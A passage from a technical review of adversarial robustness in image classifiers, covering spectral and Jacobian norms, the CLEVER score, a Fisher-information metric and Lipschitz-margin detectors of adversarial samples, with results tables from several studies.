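That penalty, Absum, also complicates the case for the norm, because a small spectral norm was evidently not necessary for resisting the single Fourier attack. Absum penalizes the absolute value of the sum of a kernel's weights, which is 4 for [1, 2, 1] but 0 for [1, −2, 1], although both have a spectral norm of 4 on eight positions with circular padding. It therefore doesn't limit the spectral norm of kernels whose weights cancel. Kanai and colleagues justify ignoring cancelled weights by noting that ReLU makes a layer's inputs positive, but a change to positive inputs can still be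 negative in places. If three neighbouring inputs go from (5, 5, 5) to (6, 4, 6), the output of [1, −2, 1] rises from 0 to 4. Absum still improved robustness to the attack about as well as limiting the true norm did, and took about a tenth of the time.

### Comparing networks that are already trained

None of this shows that layer norms can rank finished networks by robustness. Liang and Huang give two proofs that such a ranking can fail. The first shows that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of 0. For example, if one layer is diag(1000, 0) and the next is diag(0, 1000), each layer discards the coordinate that the other keeps, so the output is always 0. Layer norms can also be misleading for a network whose output varies. If the layers are diag(1000, 1, 0) and diag(0, 1, 1000), the network passes the second coordinate through unchanged when it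 is positive. Both norms are 1,000, so the product bound is a million, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

The second proof concerns networks whose true Lipschitz constant is large. It assumes that any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, so balls of radius ε around images from different classes do not touch. A function that gives the correct class number throughout each ball is therefore continuous on the balls, and a large enough network can approximate it to within 0.1. Rounding the output to the nearest class number then gives this network a robust accuracy of 100% at budget ε.

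Liang and Huang also make the Lipschitz constant large by adding two regions outside the range of valid pixel values. They require an output of about −1.1 in one and 0.1 in the other, then move the regions closer and closer together. The network has to change its output by at least 1 over a shrinking distance, so its constant grows without limit, while its behaviour on images stays the same. Sensitivity far from any image does no harm, and robustness depends on the local constant around the images the network will receive.

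Such networks provably exist, but training might rarely produce them, so Liang and Huang also measured trained networks. They trained the same four designs with three adversarial training methods and compared the layers' ℓ∞ norms with those of ordinary networks. The robust networks had similar or larger norms, and the difference was especially large for SENet-18. Choosing the network with the smallest norms would therefore often have failed to identify the most robust one.

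The comparison used the ℓ∞ norm, not the spectral norm, and the first can rise while the second stays the same. For example, if a layer with 64 channels and 1 × 1 kernels passes every channel through unchanged, both of its norms are 1. If every weight is instead 1/8 or −1/8, with the signs arranged so that the matrix is orthogonal, the spectral norm is still 1, because the layer doesn't change the length of any input. But the absolute values of the 64 weights for each output now add up to 8, so the ℓ∞ norm is 8. Adversarial training could raise the ℓ∞ norms in this way without raising the spectral norms.

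Liang and Huang argue that the two norms are strongly related because the ℓ1 norms stayed nearly constant during training when they clipped the singular values. This is weak support for comparing different training methods. They also do not describe merging normalization into the convolutions, so part of the difference may come from the arbitrary scale of the raw weights. Their finding rules out simply ranking robustness by raw ℓ∞ norms. It also casts doubt on ranking it by spectral norms, though they did not test this.

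Among the four MNIST networks of Wang and colleagues, the one with the smallest spectral measure, 4.17, had the highest adversarial error. The one with by far the lowest error had a value of 6.83, close to that of the ordinarily trained network. Among the three networks trained with an added penalty, smaller values went with higher error, the opposite of what would be expected if smaller norms meant greater robustness. These results illustrate how ranking networks by their norms can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because there are only four networks and the error measure favours one of them.

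The best evidence for ranking networks by their layer norms comes from Barsbey and colleagues, who trained a series of networks with two hidden layers, varying only how concentrated each layer's singular values were. Their theoretical limit on the damage from an attack correlated with the measured damage at 0.947. But the limit combines the concentration of the singular values, the Frobenius norms and a term for how well neighbouring layers line up, so the correlation doesn't show how layer norms alone relate to robustness. The networks also shared a design and a training recipe, which removes most of the differences in scale that make norms hard to compare.

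A direct test would be to compute the merged spectral norms of many independently trained models and, within each network design, compare them with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench already lists the accuracies for many models, and computing the norms would take only minutes per model. None of the studies discussed here made that comparison.

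## Measuring sensitivity at a particular input

An attacker can change an image only slightly, so robustness depends on how the network behaves near that image. Measuring this requires running the network on each image, and the sensitivity measured this way can be far below the bound obtained by multiplying the layers' spectral norms.

### How ReLU removes weights

As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, the network responds to changes in an image like a single matrix, its Jacobian:

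J(x) = W_K D_{K−1}(x) W_{K−1} … D_1(x) W_1

As before, each diagonal matrix D has ones for the units that are on and zeros for those that are off. A zero removes the unit's row from the preceding weight matrix and its column from the next one. Removing a row or column cannot raise a matrix's spectral norm, so the Jacobian's spectral norm, σ(J(x)), never exceeds the product bound.

A two-layer network can have the earlier matrix diag(3, 0.5) followed by ReLU as its first layer and the identity matrix as its second. The product bound is 3 × 1 = 3 for every input, but the Jacobian depends on which units are on.

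| Input | Units that are on | Jacobian | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Both | diag(3, 0.5) | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | Second only | diag(0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | Neither | diag(0, 0) | 0 |

Sensitivity varies widely between images in real networks too. In *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023) attacked 16,500 ImageNet images with DeepFool and, for each image, divided the relative change in the network's output by the relative change in the image. The ratio ranged from about 12 to 651 for AlexNet and from about 16 to 825 for VGG-19, a roughly fiftyfold difference in each network.

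### Power iteration on the Jacobian

Roth and colleagues compute the norm of the Jacobian J with the same power iteration used for a layer's norm. They start from a random vector v in the shape of the image and compute Jv, the change in the scores that v would cause if no unit switched. A backward pass, the usual way to compute a gradient, then multiplies Jv by the transpose of J.

Each image needs its own rounds of iteration, whereas a weight norm is computed once for the whole model. In training, a penalty on the Jacobian's norm therefore takes about as much computation as adversarial training with one PGD step per round. For a trained classifier with ten classes, it is simpler to compute the full Jacobian, which has only ten rows. This takes ten backward passes, one per class, and a standard decomposition then gives the norm without iteration.

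The Jacobian's main weakness is that it describes the network only until a unit switches on or off. Consider the input (−0.01, 1) in the example. The first unit is off, so the Jacobian norm is 0.5, and a change of length 0.1 should move the output by no more than 0.05. But raising the first coordinate by 0.1 turns the unit on, and the output moves by 0.27.

If the two outputs are the scores of two classes, the margin q at this input is 0.5. With the Jacobian norm as L, the formula for the safe radius, q/(√2 L), gives 0.71, yet a perturbation of length 0.175 can change the prediction. The product bound gives a radius of 0.12, which is conservative but correct.

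A Jacobian norm computed only at the image itself is likely to understate sensitivity most for fragile networks. Roth and colleagues found that the norm of an ordinarily trained network rose sharply as they moved away from test images, while that of an adversarially trained network stayed low.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

Roth and colleagues prove that one form of adversarial training is equivalent to penalizing the Jacobian's norm. Suppose the attacker wants to move the scores as far as possible with a change of length at most ε. If no unit switches within that distance, a change δ moves the scores by exactly Jδ, so they can move by at most ε · σ(J). PGD searches for the change that moves them furthest by repeatedly passing the current attempt forward through the network, passing a gradient back, and projecting the updated change to within length ε. If the steps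 are large enough that the newest gradient outweighs everything before it, this is power iteration. Training on the resulting samples then amounts to adding a multiple of ε · σ(J(x)) to the loss for each image x.

The theorem also covers ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets, with a matching norm of the Jacobian in place of the spectral norm. For an ℓ∞ budget and Euclidean distance between scores, that norm is NP-hard to compute, so the attack and the penalty use the same approximation.

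Adversarial training usually does not meet the theorem's conditions. The budget is normally large enough for units to switch, and the step size is moderate. The attack also usually raises the classification loss, which pushes the scores towards a wrong label, not necessarily in the direction they can move furthest. Experiments are needed to determine how well the equivalence holds despite these differences.

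Roth and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalization and a larger wide residual network. They limited adversarial perturbations to a Euclidean norm of 1.75, which is about the norm of a change of 8/255 in every pixel value. They chose this limit because it was just large enough to fool the ordinary small network on almost every image. For the small network, they set the strength of each penalty so that clean accuracy was close to that of adversarial training. The paper shows robust accuracy only as curves, so the last column describes them in words.

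| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robustness to a ten-step PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer | Ordinary | 93.5% | Almost none at the full budget |
| Seven-layer | Adversarial | 83.6% | Much higher |
| Seven-layer | Penalty on the Jacobian norm | 84.6% | Same as adversarial training |
| Seven-layer | Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on weight norms | 81.5% | Little better than ordinary |
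| Wide residual | Ordinary | 96.3% | Much lower than in the two rows below |
| Wide residual | Adversarial | 91.8% | High |
| Wide residual | Penalty on the Jacobian norm | 91.3% | Same as adversarial training |

They then computed the singular values of the small network's Jacobian, up to the last hidden layer, at 200 test images and at adversarial versions of them. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty lowered the singular values considerably. The weight-norm penalty hardly changed them, although it lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. Running ten rounds of power iteration per training step instead of one made no difference, so poor estimates of the weight norms were not the reason the penalty had so little effect on the singular values.

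The adversarial changes lined up most closely with the singular direction that has the largest singular value, and progressively less with those that have smaller ones. This held for every training method and is direct evidence that attacks exploit the directions that the Jacobian's norm measures. It also helps explain why training against FGSM protects poorly against PGD. FGSM uses a single gradient, which corresponds to one round of power iteration and usually leaves the vector some way from the leading direction.

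Roth and colleagues argue that the weight-norm penalty fails because a global norm counts the regions between classes as heavily as the regions around real images. Even an ideal robust classifier has to change its output sharply somewhere between the classes. As evidence, they found that adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty enlarged the regions in which most units keep their state around test images, but not around random inputs.

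Batch normalization may be another reason, since it makes the scale of the raw weights arbitrary. Farnia and colleagues gained robustness by controlling layer norms, but they used networks without batch normalization. Roth and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that penalizing raw weight norms can fail to reduce sensitivity around images, but it does not show that controlling merged norms would also fail.

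### Guaranteed bounds for a neighbourhood

A guarantee around one image needs an upper limit on the local Lipschitz constant. Computing the constant exactly is NP-complete. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, compute a cheaper upper bound in three steps:

1. Work out a range that is sure to contain each unit's input for every permitted change to the image.
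2. If the top of a unit's range is zero or less, the unit is off throughout, so delete its row and column from the weight matrices.
3. Multiply the spectral norms of the matrices that remain.

In the example, the first unit's input stays between −4.5 and −1.5 for all points within 0.5 of (−1, 1). The unit is therefore always off, and the bound is 0.5 for the whole neighbourhood. Within 0.1 of (−0.01, 1), where the Jacobian at the point itself was misleading, the input runs from −0.33 to 0.27. The unit might turn on, so its weights must stay in the calculation, and the bound is 3.

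The bound is never larger than the product bound, but it is much smaller only if many units provably stay constant. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so Huang and colleagues train networks to limit them. They cap each ReLU at a maximum learned in training, which allows a unit to be constant at that maximum as well as at zero, and they add a penalty that encourages units to stay constant. These changes let them delete more than 45% of rows and columns.

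On CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean budget of 36/255 (about 0.14), a correct answer was guaranteed for 54.3% of test images with ReLU and 60.7% with MaxMin, which sorts pairs of values. The guarantee covers any attack within this budget, but the budget is less than a third of the usual 0.5.

A newer method, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), computes guaranteed local bounds for trained networks. Its experiments compared an ordinary network with one trained under a penalty on the Jacobian, over neighbourhoods of several sizes. The bounds broadly tracked the success rate of attacks. Two networks are too few to show whether such bounds could rank models in general.

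### The CLEVER score

CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, gives up the guarantee in order to handle large networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the difference g between the score of the predicted class and the score of one other class. If the gradient of g is never longer than L near the image, no change shorter than g(x)/L can make the second class win. They estimate L by sampling:

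1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the image, compute the gradient of g at each, and keep the largest gradient norm.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is a distribution with a finite upper end, and its end is the estimate of L.
4. Divide g(x) by the estimate. The score is the result or the radius of the ball, whichever is smaller.

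Repeating the procedure for every other class and taking the smallest score gives the score for attacks that accept any wrong answer. A Euclidean budget requires the Euclidean norm of the gradient, and an ℓ∞ budget requires its ℓ1 norm (*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, 2026).

Sampling can correct the error at (−0.01, 1). Wherever the first unit is on, the gradient of the score difference has length √(3² + 0.5²), or 3.04. A sample that includes such a point gives a score of 0.5/3.04 = 0.164, just below the true distance of 0.174 to the nearest change of class.

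Weng and colleagues compared the score with the average length of the changes found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. They tested defences including defensive distillation, which retrains a network on output probabilities, and bounded ReLU, which caps each unit's output.

| Data and network | CLEVER score, ℓ2 | Average change found by Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.819 | 1.113 |
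| MNIST, convolutional | 0.721 | 1.500 |
| MNIST, convolutional with distillation | 0.865 | 1.548 |
| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLU | 0.833 | 1.337 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.219 | 0.253 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.072 | 0.195 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with distillation | 0.130 | 0.285 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with bounded ReLU | 0.045 | 0.159 |

The scores are below the attack's averages, as they should be, and on CIFAR-10 the two columns rank the networks in the same order except for which comes first. On MNIST the rankings differ more. The undefended convolutional network has the lowest score, although the attack needed a larger change to fool it than to fool two of the others. Bounded ReLU raised the score from 0.721 to 0.833 but made the network easier to attack. Weng and colleagues took the higher score as a sign that the defence worked.

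The score is sometimes demonstrably wrong for single images. With Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, had a score larger than the change that the Carlini–Wagner attack had already found. With ResNet-50 and MobileNet, at most 4% of images did.

The sampling also takes a lot of computation, with 512,000 gradients for each image and each wrong class, while the attack on CIFAR-10 ran for 1,000 iterations. In high dimensions, most of the samples are also too far from the image. The ball had a radius of 5, and in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so nearly all the sampled points are CIFAR-10 images with noise of length close to 5 added. The attack needed changes of about 0.2.

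Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised the more basic objection that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound and can be too high. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 255 levels. Its behaviour hardly changes, but its gradient is now zero almost everywhere. Every gradient CLEVER samples is therefore zero, and it rates the network as highly robust. Rounding violates the method's assumption of Lipschitz continuity, but Goodfellow shows that replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies the assumption and causes nearly the same error.

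Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, answer this by replacing the rounding step with a smooth function when computing gradients, and they tried it on a 121-layer ImageNet network. This works if the evaluator knows which step hides the gradient. Goodfellow's point that the score can fail without warning still stands, because units can also saturate until their gradients round to zero on a computer.

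### Local smoothness and robust accuracy

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a robust classifier needs local smoothness, and that this need not reduce accuracy. They first measured how far apart the classes are. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in ℓ∞, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

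If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, much as Liang and Huang assumed in their proof, a smooth and perfectly robust classifier exists. It scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class, divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. An image's own class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. A change of size r moves each score by at most 1, so no other class can score lower than the correct one. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the perturbation budget.

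The classifier in this proof depends on every possible image of every class, so the proof gives no method for training one. To see what existing methods achieve, Yang and colleagues estimated a local constant for trained networks. For each test image, they used ten PGD-like steps to search within the budget for the point with the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged the ratios. The table orders their CIFAR-10 networks by this constant. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with a penalty, weighted by β, on changes in the output near each image. Robust self-training mixes clean and adversarial losses, with weight λ on the adversarial loss.

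| Training | Local constant | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 20.67 | 85.11% | 39.58% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 | 85.55% | 46.63% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 23.15 | 84.61% | 40.89% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 23.80 | 83.87% | 41.75% |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% |
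| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 84.96% | 43.66% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% |
| Local linearity penalty | 94.68 | 91.44% | 22.05% |
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% |

The constant clearly separates the ordinary network from the rest, and across all ten networks its rank correlation with robust accuracy is about 0.68 in the expected direction. It is much less useful for choosing between networks that are already fairly smooth. The last TRADES network and the gradient-penalty network have almost the same constant, but one is twice as robust as the other. Among the three self-trained networks, the adversarially trained network, and TRADES with β = 1, the order is exactly reversed, and networks with larger constants have higher robust accuracy.

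The missing margin is a likely reason. Dividing each image's margin by its constant would be a better test. The search also closely resembles the attack, so anything that obscures the gradients PGD uses would both lower the constant it finds and raise the measured accuracy.

### The Fisher-information metric

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* proposes measuring the change in the predicted probabilities instead of the scores. If p_k is the probability of class k, the Fisher information matrix at an image x is

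F(x) = Σ_k p_k · ∇log p_k · (∇log p_k)ᵀ

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image. For a small change δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, is about ½ δᵀF(x)δ. The spectral norm of F(x) therefore indicates how much the worst small change can alter the prediction. It is at most half the square of the Jacobian's norm. The paper's own theorem gives a limit half as large for two equally likely classes, which is too low.

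Using probabilities makes the measure depend on the network's confidence, which has drawbacks as well as benefits. When one class is far ahead, the Fisher norm is approximately e^(−g) · ‖∇g‖², where g is the lead. With a lead of 5 and a gradient of length 1, the norm is about 0.007. Multiplying the last layer by 10 gives a lead of 50 and a gradient of length 10, which reduces the norm to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ but leaves the predicted classes and the adversarial samples the same. An overconfident network can therefore look almost perfectly robust.

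The paper compares the average Fisher norm with other measures for four CIFAR-10 networks, apparently trained against Carlini–Wagner samples. Higher figures mean less robustness in every column. The attack columns give the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassified after each attack.

| Network | Gradient norm | "CLEVER" | Fisher norm | Carlini–Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
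| DenseNet-121 | 0.47 | 2.93 | 2.18 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 | 1.99 | 0.77 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0.61 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.07 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The first three measures give the same order, but they are hardly independent because all three use gradients at or near the same images. The "CLEVER" column gives the largest gradient norm among 100 points near the image, and omits the original score's step of dividing the margin by the gradient norm.

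Agreement with the attack results is weaker. Every column ranks VGG16 first, but the Fisher norm ranks the transformer second, even though PGD succeeded against it more often than against any other network. The paper sets the PGD results aside because training used a different attack. This is a poor reason, since a measure meant to be independent of any attack should predict how well a network resists a new one. Averaging the reciprocal of the Fisher norm, rather than the norm itself, swaps ResNet-18 and the transformer in the ranking, which happens to match the order under Carlini–Wagner.

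Four networks can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a match is weak evidence. The attacks used 20 steps on 500 images and did not include AutoAttack, and none of the networks came from RobustBench. The paper also derives an order from the networks' designs alone, using products of layer norms. VGG16 is second from last in that order but first in the measured one.

The metric is also slow to compute, taking 3.2 times as long as the PGD attack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. A version for models whose gradients are unavailable tests random directions. For ResNet-18, it gave 0.0032, compared with 0.73 for the full method. Random directions are almost never close to the worst one, which is also why random noise does so little harm.

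### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Cost | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norms, merged and multiplied | Seconds to minutes, once per model | The weights | With the margin, a radius in which no attack can succeed, usually far too small to be useful |
| Jacobian norm | About as much as a short PGD attack, for every image | The model's gradients and typical images | Nothing once a unit switches |
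| Direct attack | From ten gradient steps per image to many times that for AutoAttack | Labelled images, a budget and usually gradients | Each success proves a weakness, but a failure proves nothing |

An adversarial attack should be the first test of a finished classifier's robustness, because it measures robustness directly and a short attack takes no more computation than the Jacobian norm. Weight norms are worth reporting when a user needs a guarantee and training has kept the norms small, or when no suitable images are available.

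The Jacobian norm is more useful for diagnosing why a network is fragile, or as a penalty in training. A detector might also use it, because it differs from image to image. It is best to compute the norm at both the original image and the adversarial sample, since a large difference means that units have switched and the norm at the original image is too low. If the norm is close to zero at most images but samples made against another model still fool the network, the network's gradients are probably hidden, and both the norm and any gradient-based attack will overstate its robustness.

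## Using the norm in a detector of adversarial samples

A detector decides for each input whether the classifier should answer or refuse. A layer's spectral norm is the same for every input, so it cannot distinguish adversarial inputs from clean ones on its own, and no published detector appears to use it as the score. The norm can still help to set a threshold for another score. It also bounds how much a perturbation can grow from layer to layer, and several detectors check for signs of that growth.

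### Scores that change with the input

According to the review in *Learning to Verify* (2026), most detectors learn or calculate a score from the classifier's internal response to the input. The score most similar to a one-layer norm seems to be the one that Sapenov and Sapenov (2026), in *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, compute for BERT, a language model. For each input, they take the Jacobian of a single layer and divide its largest singular value by a low one. This condition number, κ, measures how unevenly the layer responds to changes in different directions. The Jacobians diag(3, 0.5) and diag(30, 5) both have a κ of 6, although the norm of the second is ten times as large.

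In a fine-tuned BERT, attacked inputs had unusually high values of κ at layer 12, the last layer. This pattern appeared with all three families of attack, but not in layers 1 to 9 or in the model before fine-tuning. The attacks targeted only the model's output probabilities, so it is unknown whether an attacker who also tried to keep κ low could succeed.

*A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) describes a detector based on spectra of the image itself, treated as a matrix. The detector does not use the classifier's weights, so the word "spectrum" can mislead here.

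### A threshold on the margin

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest way to use a norm in a detector. The safe radius relies on the fact that a small change cannot move an input with a large margin into another class. So if a small change has just moved an input into another class, the input cannot have a large margin in that class.

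Suppose a network with Lipschitz constant L assigns a clean image x to class y and an adversarial version x̂ to class j, and the two images are at most ε apart in Euclidean distance.

1. At x, the score of class y leads that of class j by at least q(x).
2. At x̂, the score of class j leads that of class y by at least q(x̂).
3. Between x and x̂, the difference between these two scores therefore changes by at least q(x) + q(x̂).
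4. The scores as a whole move by at most L·ε, and the difference between two of them can change by at most √2 times that distance.

Putting these together gives

q(x̂) ≤ √2·L·ε − q(x)

The detector has no access to x, so it cannot compute q(x). But a margin is never negative, so every successful adversarial sample within the budget satisfies q(x̂) ≤ √2·L·ε. The detector flags any input whose margin is at or below this threshold.

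With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is 0.42. The detector flags an input with a margin of 0.2 and accepts one with a margin of 1.5, because no attack within the budget could have produced a margin that large. For the eight-layer network whose norms are all 3, the best available value of L is the product bound of 6,561, which raises the threshold to about 2,784. The detector still catches every attack, but only because it flags nearly every input, including one with a margin of 5.

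For a given network, L affects only the position of the threshold. It does not change how inputs rank by margin, so one could flag the same inputs by choosing the threshold directly from a set of clean images. L makes it possible to guarantee that a threshold of t catches every successful attack with a budget of up to t/(√2·L). A threshold of 0.42 covers budgets up to 0.3 when L is 1, but only up to about 0.00005 when the best known bound is 6,561.

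Thresholding the margin takes little compute, but without the guarantee it can miss adversarial inputs that receive confident wrong predictions. *Learning to Verify* describes this well-known weakness for similar scores based on the classifier's confidence. A small Lipschitz constant removes the weakness for perturbations within the budget, because it prevents the attacker from reaching a large margin in the wrong class.

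The test accepts an input if and only if its safe radius is larger than ε, which means that no change within the budget could alter the input's class. The drawback is that the detector refuses to classify any image that fails this test, even if no one has attacked it.

Zhang and colleagues tried the test on SortNet, a network designed to have a global Lipschitz constant of 1, using CIFAR-10. The test caught every successful attack, as guaranteed. The table compares its false positive rate, the share of clean images it flagged, with that of a baseline that flags an input when SortNet's certified radius is below ε.

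| Budget ε (ℓ2) | Margin test, false positives | Certified-radius baseline, false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100.0% |

Even with a constant of 1, the detector rejects more than half of all clean images at the usual budget of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues give 35–41% for this case in their discussion, but in their results those rates are for two other detectors that estimate L locally.

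They present the gap between the columns as an advantage of the margin test, but it is poor evidence that the test is better. Flagging a margin of at most √2·L·ε is the same rule as flagging a safe radius of at most ε, so the two columns should agree almost exactly. They may have computed the baseline's radius with a more cautious formula, which would explain the gap.

The guarantee also depends on L being valid for the whole network. For the batch-normalized networks that Soleymani and colleagues constructed, the weight norms alone would suggest L = 1 and a threshold of √2·ε. But when a batch lacks variation in some direction, a tiny perturbation can move the output a fixed distance away from every output such a batch can produce. If the classifier's boundary lies in that gap, the adversarial input can have a margin well above √2·ε, and the detector would accept it. This failure cannot occur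 if batch normalization uses stored statistics and is merged into the weights before the norms are computed.

### Replacing the global constant with a local search

Since the product bound is far too large for ordinary classifiers, Zhang and colleagues propose two detectors that estimate L separately at each input. Neither uses a layer norm. The simpler one, which they call D_Adv, probes the neighbourhood of an input z as follows:

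1. Record the class that the network predicts for z. All margins below refer to this class, so a margin becomes negative if another class takes the lead.
2. Run a ten-step attack from z, within distance ε, that tries to change the prediction. Stop if it succeeds, and call the final point z′.
3. Estimate the local constant as L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · max(‖z − z′‖₂, ε)).
4. Flag z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2·L′·ε.

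Suppose ε is 0.1, the margin at z is 2 and the attack lowers it to −0.5. Then L′ is about 17.7 and the threshold is 2.5. The margins sum to 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the detector flags z. If the attack had lowered the margin only to 0.5, the threshold would be 1.5 and the sum would be 2.5, so z would pass.

The attack never goes further than ε from z, so the denominator in step 3 is always √2·ε, and the threshold √2·L′·ε is always q(z) − q(z′). The condition in step 4 becomes q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′), which holds exactly when q(z′) is zero or negative. The detector therefore flags an input if the detector's own attack on it changes the prediction, and the Lipschitz constant does not affect the decision.

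The detector works because a successful adversarial sample is always within ε of the original image, which the network assigns to another class, so a sufficiently good search will find a way to change the prediction. But many clean images are also within ε of a point that the network assigns to another class, and the detector flags them too.

The second detector, D_lc, also climbs from z towards higher margins, taking ten gradient steps to a point z̃ that Zhang and colleagues call the local centroid. Points near a class boundary tend to be further from their centroid. The detector estimates L′ from z̃ and z′ and flags z if

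‖z̃ − z‖₂ ≥ (q(z̃) + q(z′)) / (√2·L′) − ε

Given the same z′, similar algebra shows that this rule flags every input that D_Adv flags, and possibly some others.

Zhang and colleagues also report a certified share for each detector. For D_Adv, a flagged adversarial sample counts as certified if L′ is at least

L* = (q(x̂) + q(x)) / (√2 · ‖x̂ − x‖₂)

which is the smallest constant that satisfies the margin inequality for that pair of images. D_lc has a similar condition that uses the centroid of x̂ instead of x̂ itself. Both conditions depend on the clean original, so experimenters can check them in a test but a working detector cannot. The certified share measures how often the theory accounts for a successful detection. It gives no assurance that the detector will catch the next attack.

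### Results on SortNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50

The table gives true positive rate, false positive rate and certified share, in percent. SortNet and VGG16 classify CIFAR-10 images, and ResNet-50 classifies ImageNet photographs. The adversarial samples for VGG16 and ResNet-50 come from BIM, an attack that, like PGD, takes repeated gradient steps.

| Network | ε (ℓ2) | D_Adv: true / false / certified | D_lc: true / false / certified |
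|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 0.1 | 99.0 / 9.3 / 58.1 | 100 / 10.1 / 36.5 |
| SortNet | 0.3 | 100 / 21.3 / 59.0 | 100 / 25.8 / 41.0 |
| SortNet | 0.5 | 99.5 / 35.3 / 65.3 | 100 / 40.7 / 50.0 |
| SortNet | 1.0 | 100 / 59.0 / 71.5 | 100 / 63.5 / 57.5 |
| VGG16 | 0.05 | 100 / 15.3 / 63.2 | 100 / 15.6 / 62.4 |
| VGG16 | 0.1 | 100 / 29.5 / 76.4 | 100 / 29.9 / 75.0 |
| VGG16 | 0.3 | 100 / 74.8 / 83.4 | 100 / 75.8 / 80.4 |
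| VGG16 | 0.5 | 100 / 92.7 / 82.6 | 100 / 93.6 / 78.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.5 / 9.0 / 20.4 | 99.7 / 9.4 / 63.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 99.8 / 24.6 / 42.9 | 99.6 / 23.7 / 72.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 99.6 / 34.4 / 38.1 | 99.3 / 32.8 / 80.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 99.8 / 54.8 / 41.9 | 99.8 / 53.5 / 76.3 |

Nearly all the true positive rates are close to 100%, so the false positive rates determine whether the detectors are usable. On VGG16 at the usual budget of 0.5, both detectors reject more than 90% of clean images.

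D_Adv's false positive rates largely reflect how fragile each classifier is. At ε = 0.1, BIM changed the prediction for 20.3% of CIFAR-10 images, and D_Adv flagged 29.5% of clean images. At ε = 0.5, these figures rose to 78.5% and 92.7%. The false positive rates are probably higher than BIM's success rates partly because they cover the whole test set, including images that the network misclassifies without an attack, which often lie near a decision boundary.

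Making the classifier more robust should therefore reduce false positives. Adversarial training of VGG16 reduced D_Adv's false positives to 29.8% of clean images at ε = 0.5, and D_Adv still detected 98.4% of adversarial images. Controlling layer norms could also reduce false positives if it made the classifier more robust, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

Other detectors strike a different balance between catching attacks and flagging clean images. ContraNet compares an input with a version that a generator reconstructs for the predicted class. In the same experiments on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, it caught 85.0% of adversarial samples and flagged 9.0% of clean images, which many users would prefer to a detector that rejects almost every input. A²D attacks the input, as D_Adv does, but its score is the effort needed to change the prediction. On a vision transformer for ImageNet at ε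 = 0.1, D_lc caught every attack with 3.6% false positives, while A²D caught 89.5% with 11.2%. At ε = 1.0, D_lc still caught more attacks (99.3% compared with 93.1%), but it flagged 26.6% of clean images, while A²D's rate stayed at 11.2%.

The detectors are much less useful for ℓ∞ budgets. On VGG16, D_lc already flagged 90.5% of clean images at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

### An attacker who knows the detector

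Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that the detector flags small margins. This attacker takes 100 gradient steps within the budget to find the wrong prediction with the largest possible margin. The evasion rates below are the shares of all attempts that both changed the prediction and escaped the detector.

| Network | ε (ℓ2) | Attack success without a detector | Evasion, D_Adv | Evasion, D_lc |
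|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.1 | 26.1% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG16 | 0.5 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
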